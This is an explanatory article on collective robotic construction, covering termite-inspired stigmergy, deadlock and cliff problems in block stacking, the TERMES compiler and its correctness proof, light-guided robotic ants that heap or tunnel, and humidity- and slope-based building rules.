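# Collective robotic construction: how many autonomous robots build together, and how they fail

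## What collective robotic construction is and why it is hard to coordinate

Collective robotic construction is the study of groups of autonomous robots that build together. A person sets the goal, such as a wall of a certain shape, and the robots fetch material and put it in place with nobody steering them. Much of the inspiration comes from insects. Kirstin Petersen's Harvard doctoral thesis, *Collective Construction by Termite-Inspired Robots* (2014), describes termites about a centimetre long that build mounds up to five metres tall with no termite in charge. Robots are a long way from matching this, and researchers disagree about how to control a group of them.

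*A review of collective robotic construction* (Petersen, Napp and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2019) gives the usual definition: "embodied, autonomous, multirobot systems" that modify a shared environment according to high-level goals set by a user. This excludes much of what people would call construction robotics. A robot working alone does not count, and most of the robots then working at large scale worked alone, as the trade publication Construction Dive noted in its report on the review. Construction Dive's examples include SAM 100, a mobile arm that lays bricks, and a printer that printed the concrete for a house in Milan within 48 hours. Robots that only move goods do not count either, because they do not modify their environment.

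Collective construction is easily confused with two neighbouring fields. In self-reconfiguring robotics, many small robots attach to one another and become the structure. In collective construction, the robots are separate from the building material, which *Collective Construction of 2D Block Structures with Holes* (2011) calls natural for larger structures that stay in place. Research on human–robot collaboration examines how a person and a machine can safely share a workspace, whereas collective construction spreads the decisions among the robots, as the architectural study *Tessellated Biomes* (2026) explains.

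Much of the theory deals with blocks. A block is one unit of building material, and a site is a position on the building grid that may hold a stack of blocks. Real robots also pour concrete or wind fibres, but blocks are convenient because a short list of stack heights describes the whole structure.

### Stigmergy: coordination through the work

In 1959 the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who had watched termites rebuild damaged nests, argued that the nest itself coordinates the insects' labour. "The worker does not direct his work, but is guided by it," he wrote, in the translation reproduced in Stigmergic Systems' *Introduction to stigmergy*. He named this stigmergy, from the Greek words for a goad and for work. One agent changes the environment, and other agents react to the change. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) credits Grassé with explaining how insects build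 together, which two earlier theories had failed to do. Some biologists had treated the colony as a single organism with laws of its own, which described the coordination without explaining it. Others, such as the French biologist Etienne Rabaud, held that each insect works as if it were alone and that the common nest is a side effect.

Grassé's main example was the termite pillar. Termites carry pellets of soil and at first drop them at random. By chance, one heap grows larger than the rest. In the classic account, the pellets give off a pheromone, a scent that attracts other termites carrying pellets, so the heap grows faster as it gets bigger. Below a critical density of termites, the scent fades before the next worker passes and no pillar forms.

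Facchini, Rathery and colleagues (2024), in *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, call the evidence for a "cement pheromone", or building scent, weak. They gave termites a damp clay disk with ready-made pillars or a wall on it, along with pellets that carried no building scent. The termites picked up pellets all over the disk but dropped them mostly on the tips of the pillars and around the edge of the clay. A pillar's tip is both its highest and its most curved part. The wall separated height from curvature because its top edge was the same height throughout but curved most sharply at the ends. In 7 of 11 wall experiments, the deposits concentrated at those ends. Facchini and colleagues conclude that termites respond to curvature, and probably sense it because water evaporates faster where the surface is more curved. For an engineer, which cue termites use matters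 less than the finding that a cue in the structure can be enough to guide building.

Robots need more exact instructions than a tendency to drop soil on damp corners. Theraulaz and Bonabeau (1995), in *Modelling the Collective Building of Complex Architectures in Social Insects*, turned nest building into rules that a computer could run. Their simulated wasps wander at random over a three-dimensional grid. They have no plan, exchange no messages and perceive only the cells next to them. Each rule specifies which type of block to put down when a wasp encounters a particular arrangement of blocks. These are local rules, meaning instructions that an agent can follow using only what it senses nearby. With 20 neighbouring cells, each empty or holding one of two types of block, there are 3<sup>20</sup> (about 3.5 billion) possible arrangements. Almost all of them trigger no action. Between 12 and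 39 rules were enough to produce the shapes resembling real wasps' nests that Theraulaz and Bonabeau later printed.

Small differences in the rules can change the result. In real colonies, paper wasps add a cell with a measured probability of 0.55 at spots where three walls already stand and 0.057 where only two do. When the simulated wasps used these probabilities, the comb came out round. When they built at every such spot they met, it came out ragged, with several lobes.

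The 1995 model also showed that this kind of building fails when the same arrangement can trigger more than one stage of the work. Agents then start the wrong stage in the wrong place, and the same rules produce a very different structure on each run.

An experiment on a living wasp shows the same fault. Wasps of the genus *Paralastor* build a mud funnel over the nest hole in five stages, and each finished stage is the cue for the next. In 1978 a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel after the third stage. The new hole resembled the nest hole where a wasp starts building. The wasp inspected the damage several times and then built a second funnel on top of the first.

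*Paralastor* is a solitary insect, but the same reasoning applies to groups. Stigmergy is useful because a builder that cannot tell its own work from another's can take over a half-finished job from anyone. However, the same builder will continue a mistake just as readily. An error cascade occurs when one agent's mistake spreads because the other agents follow their rules correctly.

### Why a misplaced block is worse than a wasted trip

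In many tasks that robots share, mistakes do little lasting harm. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of robots clearing packages from a warehouse. If each robot chooses a package independently, two may set off for the same one. One of them wastes a trip, but the mistake doesn't make the floor harder to cross or affect the next trip.

Construction robots change their environment as they build. Climbing robots travel on the structure itself, and if they coordinate by stigmergy, they also use its current state to decide what to do next. A single misplaced block can therefore leave a defect in the structure, obstruct the robots' path and mislead them about what to build next.

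Three stacks of blocks in a row are enough to show why coordination is hard. Suppose robots must climb on at stack A, cross B and leave by C. Like the robots Petersen describes, they can step up or down only one block at a time, and can place a block only at the level on which they stand. The stacks are now 2, 2 and 1 blocks high and should end up 2, 3 and 2 blocks high, so B and C each need one more block.

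| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Block on C, then block on B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Block on B first | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In the right order, a robot crosses all three stacks, turns round on the far side, where the structure is one block high, and fills C. Another robot can then stand on C and finish B. If a robot standing on A instead puts its block on B first, the drop from B to C becomes two blocks. This is a cliff, a height difference between neighbouring sites too large for a robot to climb or descend. No robot can get down to C, and a robot on B stands two levels too high to fill it. The group is in deadlock, meaning that work remains but no robot can do it.

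Both blocks belong in the finished structure and were only placed in the wrong order, so a robot that compared B with the blueprint would find nothing wrong there. Fixing the error requires removing a correct block, which many systems cannot do. The control program in Petersen's thesis and the simulated wasps only add blocks.

Flying robots avoid the cliffs that are a problem for climbing robots, but Petersen points out that drones can carry only small payloads and need complicated sensing and control to avoid hitting each other and the structure. Gaps also cause trouble, because her robots cannot push a block directly between two others. A row that grows from both ends can therefore leave a hole that no robot can fill. *Collective Construction of 2D Block Structures with Holes* notes that even a structure one block high can become impossible to finish if its design includes holes and the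 robots place blocks in an arbitrary order.

A robot's memory of the structure is of limited help, because other robots change the structure while the robot is away fetching a block, so what it saw on its last visit is probably out of date.

### Who should decide where the next block goes

One response is to have a central planner decide the actions of all robots from a model of the whole task, so it can work out in advance that C must come before B. It can also aim for a short makespan, the time from the start of a job until its last action ends. According to Petersen, however, central planning creates a single point of failure and a communication load that grows with the group, on a site where the building material itself may block the signals. Under decentralised control, each robot decides for itself. The group can carry on when it loses a member, but it is generally less efficient, since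 robots spend time searching for a place where they may build.

Between and around these two positions, researchers have developed five views of how to control a group of builders:

- Compile the blueprint into local rules before work starts, and let each robot follow them on its own, as Petersen's TERMES robots do.
- Do without a blueprint, and rely on self-organisation to produce a structure of the right general kind, much as termites do.
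- Plan the whole job centrally, and treat the robots as the planner's hands.
- Share the decisions among the robots, or let one of them lead for as long as a particular task requires it.
- Let the robots learn to coordinate through multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by trial and reward in a shared environment.

Each view has to deal with the cliff between B and C, whether by ruling it out beforehand, tolerating it, planning around it, negotiating over it or learning to avoid it.

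### Why people want such builders, and how far the field has come

The case for the research usually starts with construction workers. In the United States, they suffered fatal injuries at nearly three times the rate of the average employee, Petersen wrote in 2014, and the industry had an ageing workforce and struggled to attract young people. The 2019 review added urban growth, and expected cities' share of the world's population to rise from 54% to 66% by 2050. Researchers also want robots to build where people can hardly work. University at Buffalo's *Collective robotic construction* (2019) mentions temporary shelters after disasters and construction in space. *Cities of the future could be built by robots mimicking nature*, by Hayley Dunning of Imperial College London, describes drones that would repair buildings while people go on living in them.

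Most of these are reasons to automate construction, but not specifically to use a group of robots, since a single large machine would also keep people off a dangerous scaffold. One reason to use a group is that small mobile robots can build far beyond where they started, whereas a stationary printer needs a frame larger than the building it prints. They can also work on several parts of a structure at once, and the failure of one need not stop the rest. This last advantage is the most contested, because a robot that breaks down on the only path through a structure can block the others.

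Progress has been slow outside the laboratory. In 2014, Petersen judged that every existing system was a research prototype and that none was reliable enough to build a useful permanent structure. In 2019, the University at Buffalo said that teams of robots building cities were probably still decades away.

Laboratory work has since advanced. *Autonomous Reactive Masonry Construction using Collaborative Heterogeneous Aerial Robots with Experimental Demonstration* (2025) reports the first fully autonomous aerial bricklaying by a mixed team, in which one drone places the bricks and another applies the adhesive. New Atlas' *Just call these tiny autonomous construction robots “antdroids”* describes small Harvard robots, modelled on ants, that build and dismantle simple structures without central control, guided by light signals instead of scent.

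There is less evidence of collective construction outdoors. Romu, a wheeled robot that drives posts and interlocking sheets into the ground to check erosion, has worked in natural surroundings, but only alone. The survey *Swarm Robotics* reports that its designers studied a fleet of these robots in simulation. Groups of robots for building sites are still being funded and developed. The British architects Foster + Partners have secured funding to develop a fleet of robots and drones for timber construction, as Amy Peacock reported in *Foster + Partners unveils plans for robot construction project* (2026). Researchers at the University of Stuttgart are developing two autonomous building systems, according to *Istraživači razvijaju rojeve robota koji bi mogli sastavljati objekte bez ljudskih radnika* (2026), an article on the Bosnian news site Klix.ba.

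## Local rules compiled from a blueprint

TERMES, a project at Harvard University, addresses the cliff problem by ruling out bad placements before any robot starts work. A person specifies a structure, and a program called a compiler turns the blueprint into traffic rules. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal argued in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (2014) that any number of identical robots can use these rules to build the structure without telling one another what they have done.

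Theraulaz and Bonabeau gave simulated wasps rules and observed what nests they built. The inverse problem is to find rules that will produce a chosen structure. Werfel (2016), in *Building structures with robot swarms*, calls this even more challenging than predicting what a given set of rules will produce, which nobody can do in general either. *Local Rules for Directing the Emergence of Global Properties in Complex Structures* (2026) still describes a general method as "entirely lacking".

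TERMES solves the problem for a restricted class of structures with two kinds of rules. The traffic rules are specific to each structure and act like one-way signs. The safety checks, which a robot makes before placing a block, are the same for every structure.

### From blueprint to traffic rules

The compiler runs once, before construction, because the search can be too demanding for a simple robot's processor. It produces the structpath, a map that every robot carries, showing the final height of each site and the permitted direction of travel between neighbouring sites. The map doesn't assign tasks to individual robots or set a timetable, so it works for any number of robots.

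The compiler first flattens the blueprint into a height map, a plan view that gives the height of each stack in blocks. The map fully describes the structure because every block must rest on the ground or on another block. One site on the outer edge, with a final height of one block, becomes the seed. Its block is in place from the start, and all robots climb onto the structure there.

Next come the arrows that show the directions of travel. They have to give the robots a climbable route to every site and leave no gap for them to fill between two blocks. To avoid such gaps, the compiler makes every row start at the site nearest the seed and grow away from it. It then proceeds as follows:

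1. Draw an arrow into the seed from outside the structure.
2. Choose a site that has an arrow on at least one side and none on another. Draw an arrow across one of the open sides, and continue in the same direction to the end of the row.
3. Check whether any arrows form a cycle. Also check whether any site that has all its arrows lacks a climbable way in or a climbable way out. Exits, which are sites one block high on the outer edge, need no way out to another site.
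4. If the map fails either check, return to the last map that passed and try a different arrow. Otherwise, go back to step 2 until there is an arrow between every pair of neighbours.

A cycle of arrows can leave a gap that no robot can fill. Suppose the arrows lead all the way round a ring of sites, and the robots start in the middle of the bottom row. They build to the left, up the side, across the top and down the other side. From the bottom right corner they build a second piece of the bottom row towards the first, until only a gap between two blocks remains. Werfel and colleagues accept that some cycles would be harmless, but they ban them all to avoid writing special cases into the robots' program.

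This backtracking search either finds a valid map or shows that none exists for the chosen seed. Its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of sites. A slab of 10 by 10 sites has 180 boundaries between neighbours, each with two possible directions, which gives 2<sup>180</sup> combinations, or about 10<sup>54</sup>. Most never need to be checked, because one arrow determines a whole row and a failed check eliminates every map that contains the same mistake. Starting near the seed also helps. Werfel and colleagues report that typical structures compile much faster than the worst case.

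### What each robot does

Every robot runs the same loop. It fetches a block, follows the edge of the structure anticlockwise until it finds the seed, climbs on and follows the arrows. Where the path branches, it can take any branch it can climb. At each site it checks whether a block may go there. If so, the robot moves on to the next site, turns round and places the block on the site it has just left. Then it walks off the structure and fetches another block.

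Before placing a block, the robot compares its site with the neighbouring sites. A neighbour is a parent if an arrow leads from it to the robot's site, and a child if an arrow leads to it from the robot's site. The robot places a block only if all three conditions in the table hold.

| Site | Condition |
|---|---|
| The robot's own site | The stack is below its final height |
| Every parent site | The stack is higher than the robot's, or finished |
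| Every child site | The stack is level with the robot's, or the final heights differ by more than one block |

The parent check makes rows grow away from the seed, so that no gap opens between two blocks. The child check prevents cliffs, except those that are part of the design, such as the side of a tall wall. Robots never cross these boundaries, so the difference in height does no harm.

A row of three sites with final heights 1, 2 and 1 shows how the checks work. The first site is the seed, and arrows lead from it to the middle site, then to the end site and off the structure. The middle site is still missing two blocks, and the end site is missing one.

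| Trip | Heights before | At the middle site | At the end site | Heights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Seed finished, end site level: place block | – | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | End site too low: move on | Middle site higher: place block | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Seed finished, end site level: place block | – | 1, 2, 1 |

The rules make the robots place blocks in the order middle, end, middle. Without them, robots could put both blocks on the middle site first and leave a cliff in front of the end site. A fourth robot would find nowhere to place its block and carry it off again, because the loop doesn't test whether the structure is complete.

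Local sensing is enough because all the robots obey the same rules. In a long row one block high, if a robot finds a block at some site, every site between there and the seed must have one too, because the parent check would otherwise have prevented the placement. The robot can infer this without having visited those sites since they changed. It also doesn't matter who placed the blocks. In one demonstration, Werfel and colleagues added and removed blocks in ways the rules allow while a robot was working, and the robot carried on without needing any special response.

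### Why the rules cannot cause a deadlock

Werfel and colleagues prove that robots following the loop will correctly complete any structure for which the compiler has found a map. They establish four properties:

- The robots never create a cliff on a route that they need.
- They never make it physically impossible to add a block that the structure still needs.
- They never reach a state in which blocks could physically go somewhere but the rules forbid every placement.
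- Two robots never place blocks that conflict with each other.

Cliffs are the simplest case. A robot adds a block at its site only when every child site that robots can walk to is the same height, so the new step down is one block high. Before the placement, every parent site on a usable route is at least as high as the robot's site, so the new step up is at most one block.

A missing block becomes impossible to add only if a child site rises above an unfinished parent. The parent check prevents this by allowing a block at the child site only when the parent is higher or finished. An unfinished site can still stand higher than the child site from which a robot would have to fill it. In that case the child site is also unfinished, and work at the higher site resumes once the child has caught up.

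Werfel and colleagues use the ban on cycles to show that the rules themselves cannot cause a deadlock. Suppose that work remains but every unfinished site fails a check. Each of these sites is then blocked by an unfinished neighbour, which is blocked by another, and so on. Two neighbours cannot block each other, because a child blocks its parent only when the parent is higher, and a parent blocks its child only when the two are level. The chain of blocked sites therefore cannot go straight back to the site it just left. In a finite structure, it must either end or return to a site it passed earlier.

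If the chain ends, the last site is waiting for nothing and can take a block, which contradicts the starting assumption. If the chain returns to an earlier site, it must also return to that site's height. A step from a parent to the child it is waiting for always goes down, and a step from a child to its parent stays level. The loop can therefore contain only steps from child to parent, so it follows the arrows backwards round a cycle. The compiler has already rejected every map with a cycle, so some site can always take a block.

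Robots avoid conflicts by keeping more than one free site between them. A placement depends on the robot's site and the sites next to it, and changes only the robot's site, so this spacing ensures that the neighbourhoods involved never overlap. Where two branches merge, one robot waits for the other to pass. A robot that has waited too long on the ground leaves the work area and returns after a random interval, which reduces crowding when there is little to do.

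The proof assumes ideal robots, which never lose track of their position, misjudge a height, drop a block in the wrong place or break down on the path. Petersen writes that the framework "assumes perfect agents", and that dealing with imperfect ones would be a major extension that had yet to be undertaken. According to Harvard's announcement, the Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* (2014), the same instructions work for "five robots or five hundred", and a robot that breaks does not affect the others. The proof supports the claim about numbers but does not cover breakdowns.

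The proof shows that some site can always take a block, but not how long it will be before a robot carrying one gets there.

### Three robots and a supply of foam blocks

To show that real machines could follow the rules, Werfel and colleagues built three robots and 48 blocks. Each robot is 17.5 centimetres long, weighs 800 grams and has three motors, two to drive it on wheel-like legs and one to raise and lower its gripper. The blocks are squares of foam, 21.5 centimetres across and 4.5 centimetres thick.

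The designers developed the robots and blocks together so that the shape of the blocks would make the robots' task easier. Notches in the upper edges help a robot climb and push it back towards the centre if it drifts sideways. Magnets pull a new block into line with its neighbours. Each block has a black-and-white cross on top, which a robot's infrared sensors detect as it passes, so it can work out its position by counting sites from the seed, without an overhead camera. Each robot also emits an ultrasound pulse once a second. A robot that detects another close ahead waits, but the pulse carries no information about the building work.

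Two demonstrations with all three robots ran without errors. In one, the robots added the last four blocks to a part-built castle in 23 minutes, travelling more than 30 metres in total and climbing up or down a step 52 times. Werfel and colleagues give a count of nine for picking up and attaching blocks, but this seems to count pick-ups and placements separately, since Petersen reports four added blocks. In the other, the robots built a three-pronged structure of eight blocks from scratch in 31 minutes, or roughly one block every four minutes.

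Rosen's *Termite-inspired robots build structures without central command* reports that Stéphane Magnenat, a robotics researcher at ETH Zürich, was impressed that the scheme worked in real life. "It's not easy to combine everything and have it actually work," he said. The runs are good evidence that simple robots can carry out the rules with only their own sensors, but much weaker evidence about large groups. In the three-pronged structure, each robot had its own branch to build, so the run did not test what happens when robots pick their branches at random. A person also reloaded the block supply by hand after each pick-up.

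The larger examples, including a tower built by 20 robots, were simulated. Petersen calls the physical runs demonstrations and says that many problems had to be solved before the robots could repeat them reliably. In a longer trial, even a single robot building a small staircase needed human help.

### Structures that will not compile

Some blueprints fail for obvious reasons. TERMES robots cannot build an arch, because no block may hang over empty space. They cannot build a tower with sheer sides, because they would have no way to reach the top. A robot also cannot carry a block along a narrow passage between walls that rise above its load. Every structure needs a place to climb on and a place to climb off, both one block high and on the outer edge.

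Robots that could remove blocks could build some of the towers. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2011), in *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System*, simulated ten robots that built a tower and, beside it, a temporary staircase with one lane up and one lane down. Once the tower was complete, the robots removed the staircase layer by layer, from the top. The physical TERMES robots cannot detach blocks, so this extension has stayed in simulation. Petersen adds that a slow robot might be stranded on top, which she thinks may be acceptable if robots are cheap enough to lose.

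Other failures are harder to spot. *Compiler for Scalable Construction by the TERMES Robot Collective* (Deng, Hua and colleagues, 2020) shows two structures that differ by a single site, only one of which compiles. In the structure that fails, a robot could physically build at each site considered on its own, but no building order can complete the centre without pushing a block between two others. Deng and colleagues know of no good way to describe which structures have valid maps, so the only way to check a structure is to run the compiler on it.

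A slow compiler is therefore a serious problem. When Deng and colleagues tested the original search method on a family of impossible structures like this one, it finished within 24 hours for only one size. Each part of the map looked sound on its own, so the search had to try a vast number of combinations to rule them all out.

### Faster compilers

Deng and colleagues first made the search more efficient by choosing all the arrows around a site at once instead of one boundary at a time. This allowed the compiler to notice conflicts earlier, but it was still a search. They then replaced searching with a method that takes the finished structure apart on paper, starting from the exit. The compiler can remove a site if it meets three conditions:

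- It does not lie between two sites that are still there.
- It has a climbable route to the exit through sites that the compiler has already removed.
- Its removal does not cut off any remaining site from the start.

Each time the compiler removes a site, it draws arrows to that site from the neighbours that remain. Every arrow therefore points from a site removed later to one removed earlier, so the arrows cannot form a cycle. Since a removed site never lies between two remaining ones, it never receives arrows from opposite sides, and no robot will have to fill a gap there.

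On a laptop, this compiler handled structures of up to a million blocks in about a minute. Its running time grew almost in proportion to the number of sites, even for structures that turned out to be impossible. Deng and colleagues prove that any map it produces is valid. They also believe that TERMES cannot build any structure on which the compiler fails, but they offer an intuition for this rather than a proof.

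For structures one block high, *Pinch-Free Orientations of Polyomino Grid Graphs* (Fox and Damian, 2026) gives an even faster method. It finds directions for any connected shape, with or without holes, in time proportional to the number of sites. The running time of the method in the 2011 study of structures with holes grew with the square of that number. The new algorithm divides the shape into vertical strips and sweeps across them, first from left to right and then back, until no strips remain. Horizontal arrows follow the sweep, and vertical arrows point away from the site where the sweep entered the strip. A site can therefore receive one horizontal and one vertical arrow, but never two from opposite sides.

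This result is more general than the TERMES compiler's, but the arrows have fewer requirements to meet. Fox and Damian assume that a robot can reach any empty site, for example by flying, so the arrows do not have to provide climbable steps or lead to an exit. If robots have to bring blocks in from outside the shape, they can obey every arrow and still close an outer ring before filling the interior. With this restriction, some shapes cannot be built in any order. Fox and Damian call access from outside a global constraint, which the arrows alone do not capture. Compiled rules are easiest to justify when every danger is a relation between neighbouring sites, as cliffs and one-block gaps are.

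### The cost of wandering

TERMES robots can be slow even with a valid map, because they have no record of where blocks are missing. They wander along the arrows until they come across a site that passes the checks. If there is none on their route, they finish the trip without placing a block.

Robots waste little time on a single path, because every robot passes the place where the next block belongs. In their 2011 paper, Werfel and colleagues estimate that one robot needs time proportional to *N*(*N* + *L*) in the worst case to place *N* blocks, where *L* is the time it takes to fetch a block. With *N* robots in an unbroken line that never get in each other's way, the time falls to the order of *N* + *L*. Petersen notes that a central controller has no advantage on a single path, since it could not send the robots anywhere better.

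Suppose instead that the paths branch across a slab of 15 by 15 sites, with all the arrows leading away from one corner, and that a robot chooses each branch with equal probability. To follow one edge to the next corner, the robot has to make the same choice 14 times in a row, which happens on average once in 16,384 trips. Most robots end up in the middle of the slab, where they often cannot build because the rows have to grow inwards from the edges.

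Deng and colleagues simulated a structure of this size with stacks of different heights, 406 blocks in all. In one run, robots entered the structure almost 200,000 times before placing the last block. They then kept the same arrows and changed only the probability of taking each branch. Choosing probabilities that evened out visits to sites at the same distance from the exit reduced the slowest of 20 runs to about 15,000 entries. Choosing them with a heavy penalty for any site with too few visits worked better, with an average of 1,200 entries, so robots placed a block on about one entry in three.

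This improvement needs no extra sensors or messages, but a person or program with a view of the whole structure has to work out the probabilities in advance. As with the structpath, this planning happens in the compiler rather than at the building site.

Petersen's simulations suggest that wandering slows construction mostly towards the end of a job. On a branching structure of 341 blocks, independent robots finished the first half in only twice the time an ideal central controller would need. After about 60% of the work, progress slowed because few open sites remained and the robots could not head straight for them. She suggests letting cheap independent robots do most of the building and having a supervisor guide the last part.

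### From square foam to overlapping blocks

TERMES structures also have a weakness that traffic rules cannot fix, because stacking identical square blocks leaves straight vertical seams. A bricklayer avoids these by overlapping the bricks so that each one ties together the two below it. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Robotic Assembly of Reusable Rectangular Blocks*, extend both the compiler and the local rules to blocks that are twice as long as they are wide. Their compiler generates the possible layouts and ranks them by the length and number of their seams. For one test structure, the best layout had 37 seams running through two layers and none longer, while the worst had 33 seams running through four layers. In simulated shaking tests, towers with better overlaps withstood much stronger disturbances.

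The drawback is that a robot must sense sites up to three grid cells away, instead of only the neighbouring ones, before it can place a block safely. The new robot cuts costs by using ordinary insulation foam and steel pins in place of specially moulded blocks with magnets. The rules allow several robots to work in parallel, but the published demonstration did not test this. It used one prototype, which built an L-shaped staircase two layers high.

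## Self-organisation without a blueprint

TERMES robots need a level, empty site, blocks of one known shape and a map compiled in advance. After a landslide or on another planet, there may be no survey of the ground, and the only material may be mud or rubble. Napp and Nagpal note in *Distributed Amorphous Ramp Construction in Unstructured Environments* that systems of standard blocks are hard to extend to such places, whereas foam, mud and sandbags conform to whatever is beneath them.

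One response is to replace the exact shape with a function, such as a slope that a robot can climb, or only a tendency, such as gathering loose material in one place. The robots react to the ground and material they find, so the final shape depends on both. The drawback is that nobody can predict exactly what they will build.

### Robotic ants that follow light

Giardina, Prasath and Mahadevan (2026), in *Robotectonics*, describe how Harvard's wheeled, light-guided robotic ants gather blocks into a heap without being told where to put it. A webcam above the arena tracks the robots, a computer calculates how much light each one has left behind, and a projector shows the result on the translucent floor. Each robot measures the brightness with two sensors on its underside, one on the left and one on the right.

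Every robot adds light within a circle 2.5 centimetres across, and the light fades with time. At each point on the floor, the brightness *c* changes at the rate

d*c*/d*t* = 0.1*n* − 0.02*c*

where *n* is the number of robots whose circles cover the point and *t* is the time in seconds. Once the robots have left, the brightness halves about every 35 seconds, so the light shows where robots have been recently.

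The cooperation parameter, *C*, sets how closely a robot follows the light. It runs from 0 to 1 and divides the robot's steering between two influences:

turning rate = *C* × (turn towards the brighter side) + (1 − *C*) × (random turn)

At *C* = 0 the robot wanders at random, and at *C* = 1 it responds only to the light.

A robot that steers towards light can end up going round in circles. Giardina and colleagues first showed this with a fixed pattern that dimmed evenly from a bright centre. In scaled units, the robot's motion follows two equations:

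d*r*/d*t* = cos *ψ*

d*ψ*/d*t* = (*G* − 1/*r*) sin *ψ*

Here *r* is the distance from the centre, *ψ* is the angle between the robot's heading and the line straight out from the centre, and *G* is the gain, or how sharply the robot turns in response to a difference in brightness. When *ψ* is 90 degrees and *r* equals 1/*G*, neither *ψ* nor *r* changes, so the robot circles at a constant distance. A higher gain gives a tighter circle. The real robots behaved as the equations predict.

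When the robots produce the light themselves, a circling robot keeps brightening the same patch, and the contrast at the edge of the patch keeps the robot turning. Giardina and colleagues call this a trapping instability. Some ants similarly follow their own reinforced trail in circles until they die of exhaustion.

A trap forms only if the gain is above a critical value. In *Collective phototactic robotectonics*, an earlier version of the study, Giardina, Prasath and Mahadevan (2022) calculated that this value falls as 1/*n* when *n* robots share a patch, because each one adds light. A gain between a fifth and a quarter of what a lone robot would need therefore traps five robots but not four. The experimenters chose a gain that allowed traps to form with five or more robots, so a lone robot keeps exploring and a building site starts only where several robots come together.

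With *C* = 1, a robot picks up a block where the brightness is below 20% of the maximum and drops it where it is above 60%, so blocks move from the dim edge of the arena to the bright patch where robots are circling. One sentence in the main text of *Robotectonics* reverses this rule, but the appendix and the results support the version given here.

For the building trials, Giardina and colleagues placed 200 cylindrical plastic blocks around the edge of a 67 by 56 centimetre arena. They tested five values of *C*, with five runs of up to ten minutes at each. At low values the robots left blocks scattered about, and at high values they quickly built a single round cluster. In further trials, robots without the brightness thresholds dropped blocks at random, mostly near the boundary. Robots that had the thresholds but could not follow light still formed clusters, but very slowly.

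No robot leads the group, but the system depends on a camera, a computer and a projector that cover the whole arena. A person also rearranged the blocks around the edge during trials to keep the supply even. The resulting cluster of cylinders sat on a flat floor and did not have to bear a load or provide shelter. The 2022 version calls this "construction", but the 2026 paper mostly uses "aggregation", which is more accurate.

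### Switching from building to dismantling

The second parameter, *K*, runs from −1 to 1 and controls how robots collect and deposit blocks. Its size sets how likely a robot is to pick up a block it finds, and its sign determines whether the group builds or dismantles. At *K* = −1 the thresholds swap roles, so robots pick up blocks in bright light and drop them in dim light.

To test dismantling, Giardina and colleagues stacked the cylinders seven layers deep along one wall and set *K* to −1 and *C* to 1. The robots dig only where the light is bright, and a bright patch might never form beside the blocks on its own, so the experimenters projected a spot of light about four centimetres wide where they wanted the tunnel. The robots then tunnelled through the layers until one reached the wall.

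A mathematical model of the group shows the same reversal. It represents robots, light and building material as densities across the floor. Where both the light and the density of robots exceed set thresholds, the density of material, *ρ*, changes at the rate *kρ*. Elsewhere it stays constant. Changing *k* from positive to negative makes heaps shrink instead of grow.

Harvard SEAS's *Simple Robots That Collectively Build and Excavate Are Inspired By Ants* presents the switch as a strength because it lets one swarm both build and excavate. It is also a hazard for anyone who has to predict what the swarm will do. A wrong sign in one setting would make the robots take apart the structure they were meant to extend, even though every robot was following its program correctly. To identify the fault, an observer would have to compare the brightness where a robot picked up a block with the brightness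 where it dropped it.

The number of robots matters too. Four robots may wander indefinitely, while five running the same program can start a building site. The settings and group size are enough to predict whether the group will heap, scatter or dig, but not where a heap will start, because that depends on where enough robots happen to meet.

### Humidity as a building cue

A change in the surroundings can alter the result as much as a change in the program. According to one theory, termites deposit wet soil at the edge of the humid air that fills their mound. In calm weather, this air extends beyond the mouth of a tunnel, so the deposits lengthen the tunnel and move the edge further out. Wind pushes the edge back to the mouth, so termites following the same rule seal the tunnel.

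Testing the theory on live termites is difficult because they may also respond to carbon dioxide or moving air. In *Validating a Termite-Inspired Construction Coordination Mechanism Using an Autonomous Robot* (2021), Carey, Bardunias and colleagues instead built a robot that used humidity as its only cue for when to place a block. It collected a foam block at the back of a short tunnel with a wet floor and moved forward in small steps, measuring the humidity just above the floor. When the relative humidity fell below 75%, it placed the block against a wall or an earlier block and went back for another. It dripped water as it moved, to imitate the moisture in fresh soil.

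Carey and colleagues ran at least six trials under each of three conditions. Each trial ended after 14 blocks, or earlier if no gap wider than five centimetres remained.

| Air outside the tunnel | Water in the robot's tank | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Still | Yes | Robot extended the tunnel |
| Blown by a fan | Yes | Robot closed the tunnel, less neatly |
| Still | No | Robot closed the tunnel |

The robot followed the same rule throughout. The experiment shows that humidity alone is enough to produce both building patterns, but not that termites rely on it alone. It also doesn't test how a group coordinates, since there was only one robot, and a person supplied the blocks and extended the tunnel's transparent roof after each trip. Carey and colleagues show only that the robot responds consistently to wind and dryness, and they prove nothing about the final shape.

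### Ramps over unmapped ground

The main objection to building without a blueprint is that nobody can guarantee the final shape. An engineer has no drawings to check, and a client who needs a doorway in a particular place cannot be sure of getting it there. But some tasks only require the structure to have a certain property, not an exact shape. For example, a rescue robot that has to get over a bank of rubble needs a passable ramp, whatever its outline. Napp and Nagpal give a rule for building such a ramp and prove that it works.

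The rule uses three measurements of the robot. *K*, which here has nothing to do with the robotic ants, is the steepest slope the robot can climb. *ε* is the largest step it can cross, and *d* is a distance of roughly its own length. The robot repeats three actions:

1. Drive towards the goal until two points ahead, no more than *d* apart, differ in height by more than *ε* + *K* × the distance between them.
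2. Deposit material on the lower point, at least *ε* high but no higher than a slope of *K* down from the upper point would allow.
3. Back up by 2*d* and try again, since the new heap may itself be too steep.

In one simulation *K* was 0.5, *ε* was 0.05 and *d* was 0.2, so two points 0.2 apart could differ in height by up to 0.15. If a wall is higher than that, the robot puts material at the foot of the wall. If the edge of that heap is too steep, the robot adds more material further back. The ramp grows backwards from the wall until it is long enough, although the robot never calculates its length.

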